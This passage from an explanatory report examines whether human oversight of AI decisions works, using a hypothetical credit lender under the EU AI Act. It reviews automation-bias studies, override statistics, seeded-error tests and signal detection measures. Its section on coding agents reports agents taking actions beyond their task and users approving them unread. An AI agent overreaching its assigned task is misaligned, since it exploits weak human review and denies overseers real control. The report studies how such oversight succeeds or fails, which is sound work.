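People who could barely distinguish fake reviews from real ones also could not tell whether the AI's verdicts were good. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Most of these experiments used older systems, mainly classifiers, but newer ones seem to produce the same pattern. A meta-analysis limited to generative AI, published in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find studies and extract the results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison. The agents may have misread some papers, and the authors checked only small samples by hand. Results vary greatly between experiments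 in both analyses, so neither average predicts what would happen at a particular company.

The knee experiment is one exception. The AI was right about 91% of the time and the clinicians 87%, but together they reached 96%. Losses can also come from trusting the AI too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

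The result was similar under the lender's referral rule, where officers who reviewed all 2,000 outputs introduced more errors than they corrected. Review was still worthwhile there because a wrong override did far less harm than a wrong output. The experiments treated all errors equally, but oversight is meant to prevent the harmful ones. However, a company can defend its reviewers on these grounds only if it knows which errors they catch, and few companies do.

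In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory. The credit officer could, for example, verify the income and debts and leave the risk estimate to the model.

### Override records from working systems

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software calculates a risk level, and the officer can raise it but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation, which audited the system from outside in 2022, reported that officers kept the software's result in about 95% of cases.

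Polish job centres changed results even less often. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Reported reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

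In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from company records that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each diagnosis with a list of approved tests and procedures, and a former company doctor described signing the rejections in batches of 50. Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that the process sped up payment for routine claims and did not deny anyone care because it applied after treatment.

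Reviewers in working systems sometimes catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the call and the county's records, which probably helped them notice that something was wrong.

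### What a low override rate proves

A low override rate is consistent with rubber-stamping, but also with a model that is rarely wrong. Suppose four officers at the lender each review a full day's 2,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong:

| Officer | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 100 | 0 | 5% |
| Finds 60% of errors | 60 | 0 | 3% |
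| Overrides at random | 3 | 57 | 3% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The second and third officers have the same override rate, but one is twenty times as useful as the other. The best possible officer would override only 5% of the time. Spanish police change VioGén's result about as often, so that rate alone doesn't show whether they are excellent or careless.

The rate becomes informative once there is an estimate of how often the system is wrong. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than they make overrides. So if *o* is the override rate and *p* the share of wrong outputs, the share of errors they catch, *c*, has an upper limit:

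$$c\le\frac{o}{p}$$

If the lender's officers overrode decisions at Poland's rate of 0.58%, they would catch at most 11.6% of the errors. Polish staff could have caught more than half of the wrong profiles only if fewer than 1.2% of profiles were wrong. An error rate that low is hard to believe for software that sorted unemployed people into three groups. This is a fairly strong case against the Polish arrangement, but it depends on a judgment about the software as well as on the override rate.

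For some systems, it is unclear what counts as a wrong output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can judge whether a decision is biased towards the machine without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. If VioGén rates a woman's risk as low and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been right, or the police may have protected her, or she may have been lucky. People may also disagree about which outcome is fair, even when they have all the facts. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias in a legal case.

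Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If the lender fixes its debt data, officers will have fewer reasons to override, and the rate will fall because the feedback loop works. It will also fall if officers get tired. The lender could distinguish the two by placing known mistakes among the real cases and checking how many the officers catch.

Review time is better evidence, but only at the extremes. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but the knee clinicians averaged 9.4 seconds per scan with AI and were right 96.4% of the time, so a short review is not necessarily careless. The lender should work out how long it takes to open a file and compare the two or three most important figures, then investigate any shorter reviews.

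### Approval before release

All this evidence concerns output review. The best-known research on approvals before release comes from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. In its 2019 survey, organisations that required external approval, such as from a change board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. It recommends that colleagues review each change during development, with automated tests to catch problems early.

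The survey shows a correlation, and organisations with fragile software may have introduced strict approvals because of past failures. Still, the explanation DORA's researchers favour is plausible: an outsider who sees a large change late, and only in summary, has little chance of finding a subtle fault. The lender's compliance officer is in much the same position at the release gate.

The finding on failed changes carries over to AI less well. DORA counts a change as failed if it causes trouble in service and needs an urgent fix, and teams usually discover such failures within hours or days. If a new version of the credit model underrates self-employed people, the service keeps running and no one calls for a fix. A survey about outages cannot show whether outside reviewers catch this kind of error. They may even be more likely to catch it than the developers' own colleagues, who often share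 the developers' assumptions and deadlines.

Gaudeul and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for release review. They compared oversight before use, which makes the AI fair, with oversight during use, which lets people override it. Removing gender and nationality from the model eliminated the gender gap, whereas leaving both in and relying on professionals to correct the advice did not. Removing them also lowered the banking model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%, and a risk owner should decide before release whether that kind of trade-off is acceptable.

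Release reviewers will also increasingly have to examine code that AI wrote. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Gao and colleagues which found that teams merged changes co-written by AI faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, than changes by people alone. The faster merging might be because the changes were simpler. But if the lender's developers use such tools, the DORA advice to rely on colleagues' reviews is weaker than in 2019.

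### People who oversee agents and AI tools

Coding agents ask for permission before actions such as running a command or reading a file, so their users act as reviewers many times a day. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, which was not a significant difference. A company therefore can't infer much about how someone handles approvals from how carefully they review code.

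Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers review more closely. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more. The developers described their own habits, and the sample was not representative, so the percentages are rough. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in the code, did approve four of the seven types of action less freely.

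In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond its task. Those who had to decide on each action approved 96 of 238 overreaching ones, or 40.3%. They stopped the other 60% or so, which happens to match the catch rate the lender assumed. But 18 decisions in a simulated day is a lighter workload than many developers have.

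*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents' problems with files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command without its effect, so even an attentive user could not have judged the command. Because the reports only cover cases that went wrong, they cannot show how often review succeeds.

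Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure and what was at stake, and they warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a real preference. Training on reviewers' verdicts has the same problem as training on a tired user's approvals, which will teach software to allow nearly every action, including ones the user doesn't want.

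Slower review work has problems besides fatigue. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The workload was tolerable, but the tutors found the task repetitive and could not see whether their feedback made any difference. For most of the term it made none, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first and used it to update the assistant only once.

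The researchers then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read and a sharing feature that put them in touch with each other. Both helped, but the tutors still doubted that their work mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can replace a working way for the overseer's feedback to reach the system. The study involved only eight people and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught. But it gives the lender a second reason to build its feedback loop, because officers who report the same debt error 30 times and never hear back may stop reporting it.

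### Green's critique

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and drew on evidence of this kind to make two main arguments.

People mostly cannot do what human oversight policies ask of them, and the policies also do damage. A government can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, which makes the algorithm look acceptable without correcting its flaws. When harm follows, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to intervene. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn of an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm.

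Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review this justification before the agency could go ahead. Walter (2023) similarly argued, in response to the draft AI Act, that people should monitor AI only in uses where there is proof that their monitoring prevents harm.

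The argument about ability is too strong as a general claim. The knee clinicians and the Allegheny staff both caught a useful share of errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece otherwise quite critical of human oversight, accepts that it can work and gives the example of drivers who took over when their autonomous cars were getting into danger. But Green is right that nobody should assume success, because the same kind of professional with the same kind of screen can catch most errors in one setting and few in another.

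The argument about legitimacy is harder to test, because it concerns what would have happened without the promise of oversight. The AI Act partly answers it, since a credit lender must meet the requirements on risk management, data and accuracy whether or not a person checks the outputs, and cannot escape the high-risk category by adding a reviewer. The Act does less about blame. Whatever training and support the lender has provided, it will still find it easier to discipline a credit officer who misses an error after a long day than to admit that the caseload was unmanageable.

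### Four conditions for effective oversight

The most systematic reply to Green is that oversight works under conditions that one can state and check. Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed four, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise. An overseer is effective if and only if all four hold:

- **Causal power:** the person has the means to intervene and reduce the risk.
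- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough to recognise the risk and deal with it.
- **Self-control:** the person is in charge of their own actions and is not, for example, exhausted or drunk.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person is motivated to do the job properly.

Applied to the cases above, with some guesswork where the evidence is thin, they give this picture:

| Case | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
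|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee clinicians | Yes | Good: scan, history and AI's confidence | Probably | Probably |
| Professionals in the JRC experiment | Yes | Partial: knew of the bias, got no feedback | Probably | Mixed: own preferences and company interests |
| Spanish police | Only to raise the risk level | Fairly good: can question the victim | Unknown | Unknown |
| Polish job centre staff | On paper | Unclear | Weak: little time | Weak: feared their supervisors |
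| Cigna's doctors | Yes | None in 1.2 seconds | Weak: signed in batches | Doubtful |
| Allegheny hotline staff | Yes, sometimes with approval | Good: call and county records | Unknown | Probably |
| Developers with coding agents | Yes | Often poor: commands without effects | Weak after many prompts | Probably |
| Statistics tutors | Weak: feedback used once | Good | Yes | At risk: saw no effect |

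People caught a good share of errors where they had independent information about the case. The failures fit this pattern too, since Cigna's doctors and many developers approved things they had not really looked at. Causal power, which organisations can document most easily, hardly separates the good cases from the bad ones, because nearly everyone in the table had some kind of override.

The table also shows that the conditions can explain failures afterwards but are not much use for predicting them, because it is easy to find a missing condition once oversight has failed. The knee clinicians seem to have met all four, yet wrong advice still changed about a quarter of their correct answers. If they lacked epistemic access in just those readings, nobody could know whether that condition holds without first measuring how many errors people catch. It seems more sensible to treat the conditions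 as matters of degree. A company can use them to decide where to look for problems and to rule out an arrangement that clearly lacks one, but not to establish that an arrangement works.

The lender can check its officers against the four conditions of causal power, epistemic access, self-control and intentions before it spends anything on measurement. The officers have causal power because they can override a refusal before six o'clock. Their epistemic access is good for a wrong debt figure, which they can compare with the credit register. It is poor for a wrong judgment about self-employed people, where they have only the file the model used and no repayment results. Self-control depends on the caseload, and an officer with several hundred refusals to check in an afternoon does not have it. Intentions depend partly on what the lender rewards. If it pays officers by the number of files they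 close, or asks them to justify every override but never an approval, the easiest thing for an officer to do is accept the model's decision.

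## Testing and documenting that oversight works

A lender can give its credit officers authority, information, time and good incentives, and still not know how many wrong outputs they catch. The AI Act prescribes no method for measuring this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to empirical tests.

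### Checklists or tests

An auditor can turn Article 14 into a checklist: the lender has told its officers about automation bias and trained them in the system's limitations, and the system has a stop button. This kind of audit is cheap, and two auditors would probably reach the same result. Companies can also see in advance what they have to do, which matters most to small ones without a compliance department.

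But the checklist items record what oversight a company has set up, not whether it works. The Polish job centres could have ticked "staff can change the result", although staff hardly ever did so. A longer list would not solve this. Langer and colleagues point out that one could keep adding items endlessly, for example on the skills an overseer needs or how long a shift may last.

In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while someone records whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it requires people who can design and interpret such studies, and the results may not apply to other uses.

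The bigger problem is that if the lender's officers catch 60% of errors, there is no agreed benchmark for judging whether that is enough. For fairness, even what counts as an error is disputed, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one possible. In its 2025 guidance, the EDPS calls for standard metrics so that companies and regulators can check whether human involvement corrects errors. Until such metrics exist, the lender can at least set its own minimum before the test, as it does for the model's error rate.

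Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by adding a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. The Polish case suggests a different rule, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong result. The lender should therefore use a checklist to rule out arrangements that cannot work, such as those that give officers no way to override, and test only those that pass.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a partial step towards testing and documenting that oversight works. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a formal test of compliance, and several of its items require institutions to measure something, such as the share of errors that operators detect. But an institution could tick that item even if its operators detected very few errors.

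### A test with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the tester places among real cases to see whether reviewers find it. Airports already do this. In Threat Image Projection, software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether they found or missed the item. The EDPS presents it as a model for keeping the overseers of automated decisions attentive. The lender could run a similar test in six steps:

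1. Define the errors that matter, and create examples whose right answer is beyond dispute.
2. Add them to the officers' work at a realistic rate.
3. Hide from the officers which files are part of the test.
4. Measure hits, false alarms and time.
5. Compare the result with what would have happened without review.
6. Repeat the test after changes.

**Defining the errors** is harder for bad judgments by the model than for wrong data. An out-of-date debt is easy to seed, because the credit register shows the right figure. But if a refused applicant later repays a loan, that doesn't show the refusal was wrong, because most people with a 31% risk of default also repay. To test whether officers notice bad judgments, the lender could take self-employed applicants whom the model would approve and raise their estimated risk of default by 15 percentage points, with nothing in the file to justify the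 increase. It should seed wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals.

The mix of errors in a test affects the share that officers catch. Suppose they catch 48 of 60 out-of-date debts and 12 of 40 raised estimates. That is 60% overall, but if four out of five real errors are bad judgments like the raised estimates, the same officers would catch only 40%. The lender should report the catch rate for each kind of error separately.

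The error rate in a test matters because people become less vigilant when errors are rare. A test in which half the files were wrong would need only 200 files for 100 errors, but it would probably make the officers look better than they are. At a 5% error rate, a separate test with 100 errors takes 2,000 files and 333 hours. Adding known errors to the officers' daily work takes much less extra time, since they read the other files anyway. If they review 250 files a day and the lender adds one such error per 100, it will have 100 results after 40 working days. The share of wrong files rises only from 5% to about 6%.

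**Hiding the test** means making seeded files look like any others and sending them at irregular intervals. The log must still identify them so that software can exclude them from override statistics, drift reports and training data. Otherwise, a batch of seeded debts would look to an analyst like a new fault in the data.

A hit should count only if the officer corrects the error before the letter would be sent. Gaube and colleagues note that error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available intervention works. The lender should therefore record separately whether the officer noticed the error and whether the correction took effect.

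A false alarm is an override of a correct output. The lender can't count false alarms from ordinary files, because an officer who overrides an output may have found a real error. So it should also plant files whose outputs it has confirmed as correct. Together, 200 of these files and 100 with seeded errors add 50 hours of reading over the 40 days.

Comparing outcomes with and without human review shows whether the officers prevent more harm than they cause. The EDPS checklist also recommends periodically testing how operators decide without the system. If officers judge an application correctly on their own but accept the model's wrong output, the output is misleading them. If they judge it wrongly both with and without the model, they may lack the necessary information or skill.

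The same checklist recommends **re-evaluating oversight** whenever the system changes, because an update can make the operators' training obsolete. The lender retrains its model every month, so running a full test after each update would mean testing constantly. It could instead seed a few errors continuously and run a full test only when it changes the officers' screen, the explanations, the caseload or the rule for choosing cases.

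The record of one test might read:

```
test:              output review, model version 15, June and July
minimum:           catch half of each kind of error (set on 20 May)
old debts:         48 of 60 caught, plausible range 68% to 88%
raised estimates:  12 of 40 caught, plausible range 18% to 45%
false alarms:      10 of 200 correct files
median time:       9 minutes
result:            passed for old debts, failed for raised estimates
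```

The officers failed on raised estimates. More training might not help, because little in the file would show them that an estimate is too high. Hiding the model's score until they have recorded their own view might help. But the EDPS warns that a system is not ready for use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly, so if the real model often makes this error, the lender should correct the model first.

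### Seeding live work without harming anyone

The EDPS recommends injecting anomalies regularly, but only when this neither impairs the operators' performance nor affects individuals. An airport can easily meet the second condition, because the weapon it inserts exists only on the screen. A lender could violate it by changing 100 real applicants' approvals to refusals to see whether officers noticed. If the officers caught 60% of these errors, 40 applicants would be wrongly refused. Software could intercept the refusal letters, but the applicants would still wait longer, and some would lose their loans if the software failed.

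The lender should therefore never alter a live applicant's result. It can test with invented applicants or with changed copies of old files, stripped of names and other identifying details. It can also block these test files from payments, outgoing mail and real credit records. Each test file needs a matching entry in a test copy of the credit register, because an officer who looked up the debt and found nothing would realise that the file was a test.

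Even harmless files can affect real applicants indirectly. They take up officers' time, though at seven or eight a day this is only about 3% of the work. More seriously, officers who expect tricks may start to see errors that aren't there and override correct outputs. If false alarms rise after seeding begins, the lender should seed fewer files or stop.

In fairness to its officers, the lender should tell them that it seeds errors, how it uses the results, and that they won't be punished for missing one. The EDPS advises organisations to respond to failures by reviewing the system instead of looking for someone to blame. The lender also shouldn't rank officers by their results, because each officer sees too few seeded errors. If 100 errors are split evenly among ten officers, each sees ten, and an officer who catches six could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 31% to 83%.

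Feedback to individuals is still useful because officers may otherwise wait a year to learn whether a decision was right. With a seeded error, the lender can tell them a minute after they decide.

Release reviewers are harder to test because they see few cases. The lender could train a version that relies heavily on postcode and check whether the credit specialist blocks its release in a test environment. But even if the specialist caught five out of five such versions, the true catch rate could be as low as 55%. These exercises are better for finding a missing check than for measuring a reviewer's skill.

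### Two officers with similar ability

Suppose one officer catches 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 5% of correct ones, while a second catches 30% and wrongly overrides 1%. The first officer may catch more errors mostly because they are more willing to override, rather than because they are better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

Signal detection theory separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory assumes that each file makes the officer more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average, but some correct outputs raise more than some wrong ones, so the officer has to choose how much suspicion is enough to override.

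The officer's sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and correct outputs make, measured in standard deviations. The response threshold, *c*, shows how much suspicion the officer needs before overriding. The lender can calculate both from the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

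Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. A *d′* of zero means that the officer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all. At a 5% error rate, the two officers compare as follows:

| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 60% | 30% |
| Correct outputs overridden | 5% | 1% |
| All outputs overridden | 7.75% | 2.45% |
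| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.25 + 1.64 = 1.9 | −0.52 + 2.33 = 1.8 |
| Threshold, *c* | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The first officer overrides three times as often as the second, but the two are about equally good at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. If the second officer became as willing to override as the first, and overrode 5% of correct outputs, the theory predicts that they would catch about 56% of errors.

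Which officer serves the lender better depends on what mistakes cost. The next table uses the figures from the rule for choosing cases, where a missed error costs €2,000 and a review costs €15. It assumes that either one officer's habits or the other's apply to all 2,000 outputs in a day.

| | No review | Like the first officer | Like the second officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 100 | 40 | 70 |
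| Correct outputs overridden | 0 | 95 | 19 |
| Total cost if a wrong override costs €200 | €200,000 | €129,000 | €173,800 |
| Total cost if a wrong override costs €2,000 | €200,000 | €300,000 | €208,000 |

The first officer's habits are better as long as a wrong override costs less than about €790. At €2,000, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing nothing, whichever officer does it, so the lender should send its officers only the riskier cases.

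The lender should also correct the two officers differently. If the first officer's false alarms cost the lender too much, it could require a checkable fact for each override or have a colleague confirm the override. Confirming 155 overrides a day is far less work than reading 2,000 files twice. If the second officer misses too much, the lender should find out why they are reluctant to object. They may believe that the model is almost never wrong, or the lender's rules may make overriding more work than approving. Telling them the real error rate and showing them the seeded errors they missed would address the first cause.

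Neither change makes an officer better at recognising errors. To do that, the lender has to raise *d′*, usually by giving officers better information or more time. If a link to the credit register raised *d′* to 2.5, the first officer could catch about 80% of errors with no more false alarms than before.

These results are less precise than they look. Suppose each officer reviews 100 seeded errors mixed with 1,900 outputs that the lender has confirmed as correct, which would take one person about two months. The plausible range for the catch rate is 50% to 69% for the first officer and 22% to 40% for the second. The test is precise enough to distinguish these two rates, but not to show that an officer who caught 60 errors in January and 52 in June had got worse. The officers' *d′* values differ by 0.1, with a margin of about 0.4 in either direction, so the test cannot establish who is more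 sensitive. Halving these margins would take four times as many files. For most purposes, the lender should therefore pool the whole team's results.

### What an assessor should ask for

The lender carries out its own conformity assessment, so the first assessor will probably be an internal auditor. A good source of questions is the toolkit that Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, developed with a bank. It turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions. They concern recruitment systems that use another company's language model, but many of them also suit credit scoring. Adapted to the lender, some of the most useful are:

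- Which oversight measure addresses each risk in the risk assessment?
- If two officers disagree about a case, who decides?
- After someone stops the system, what happens to the cases it has already processed? If the head of credit halts the letters at three o'clock, the refusals that left that morning came from the same faulty model.
- How much time passed between the first log entry about a risk and the decision to suspend the system?
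- How does the lender verify that its officers interpret the output correctly?

The assessor should ask for evidence with each answer, such as a log or a test report. The toolkit has 40 questions on Article 14, but none about the share of wrong outputs that overseers catch, so the assessor should add one. Punzi and colleagues leave user studies of the toolkit to future work, so it is unknown whether teams that use it build better oversight.

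Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, go a step further with software that reads a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire and identifies what is missing. Five of its 20 types of gap concern human oversight. The lender could look for each with a small practical test:

| Gap | How it might look at the lender | A practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight measures are missing or only partly in place | The six o'clock hold covers letters but not emails | Send a test refusal through each channel |
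| The interface does not let people understand the system and intervene | Officers see the score but not the register entry | Watch officers work through ten files |
| People cannot disregard, override and reverse outputs in time | An override takes effect the next morning | Time each of the three actions separately |
| Nobody receives automatic warnings | Drift alerts go to a mailbox that no one reads | Trigger an alert and see who responds |
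| Overseers lack information about the system | Officers think 31% is a ranking | Ask officers to explain an estimate |

The evaluation of the software was small, covering 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems. A compliance specialist and an AI engineer had identified 37 gaps in these items. The software achieved an F1 score of 0.831 out of 1. F1 combines the share of real gaps found with the share of reported gaps that are real. The published figures imply that the software found 32 of the 37 gaps and reported eight false ones. The best alternative, a general language model given a few examples, scored 0.533, which implies that it found 24 real gaps and reported 29 false ones.

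This is a clear improvement, but it provides little evidence about human oversight. The paper's table lists oversight gaps for only two of the nine systems and no override gaps, although according to the text one system had all five types of gap. Driouich and colleagues also did not formally measure at scale how far the two experts agreed. The software identified every case where a company kept logs for less than six months, since it only had to compare two numbers. It was less reliable at judging whether overseers had enough information (F1 score of 0.68). It also works from the company's own description, so it could not detect that officers approve files without reading them.

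For that, an assessor needs records of what people did. The most useful ones differ in what they can prove:

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Job descriptions, training records and rotas | Trained people had the task and were on duty | Whether they catch errors |
| Drills of the override and stop functions | The controls work on this version, and how quickly | Whether officers use them when they should |
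| Override log with reasons | Officers change some outputs, and why | What share of errors they catch |
| Log of approvals, with the time each file was open | The caseload, and whether anyone opened the file | Whether a long review was careful |
| Results from seeded errors and correct files | Hits and false alarms for the errors tested | Errors that nobody thought to seed |
| Officers' decisions without the model's output | Whether the model sways them | Who was right, if the right answer is unknown |
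| Issue records that link verdicts to changes | Verdicts reach the system | Whether the changes helped |

Because Article 12 does not require a credit lender to log overrides, some of these records will exist only if the lender decides to keep them. The lender should store them in the evidence bundle with the model version they apply to. A test of version 15 is weak evidence about version 22, particularly if the officers' screen has changed since the test.

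The EDPS recommends regular external audits that examine the people as well as the technology. Auditors should check how much operators rely on the system, whether they see its output before or after forming their own view, whether its alerts tire them, and whether the organisation encourages them to disagree. Much of this is hard to see in documents, so an assessor could pick 20 overrides and 20 approvals at random and ask the officers to review them again. The approvals matter more because they include any errors the officers missed, and the lender has probably already examined its overrides.
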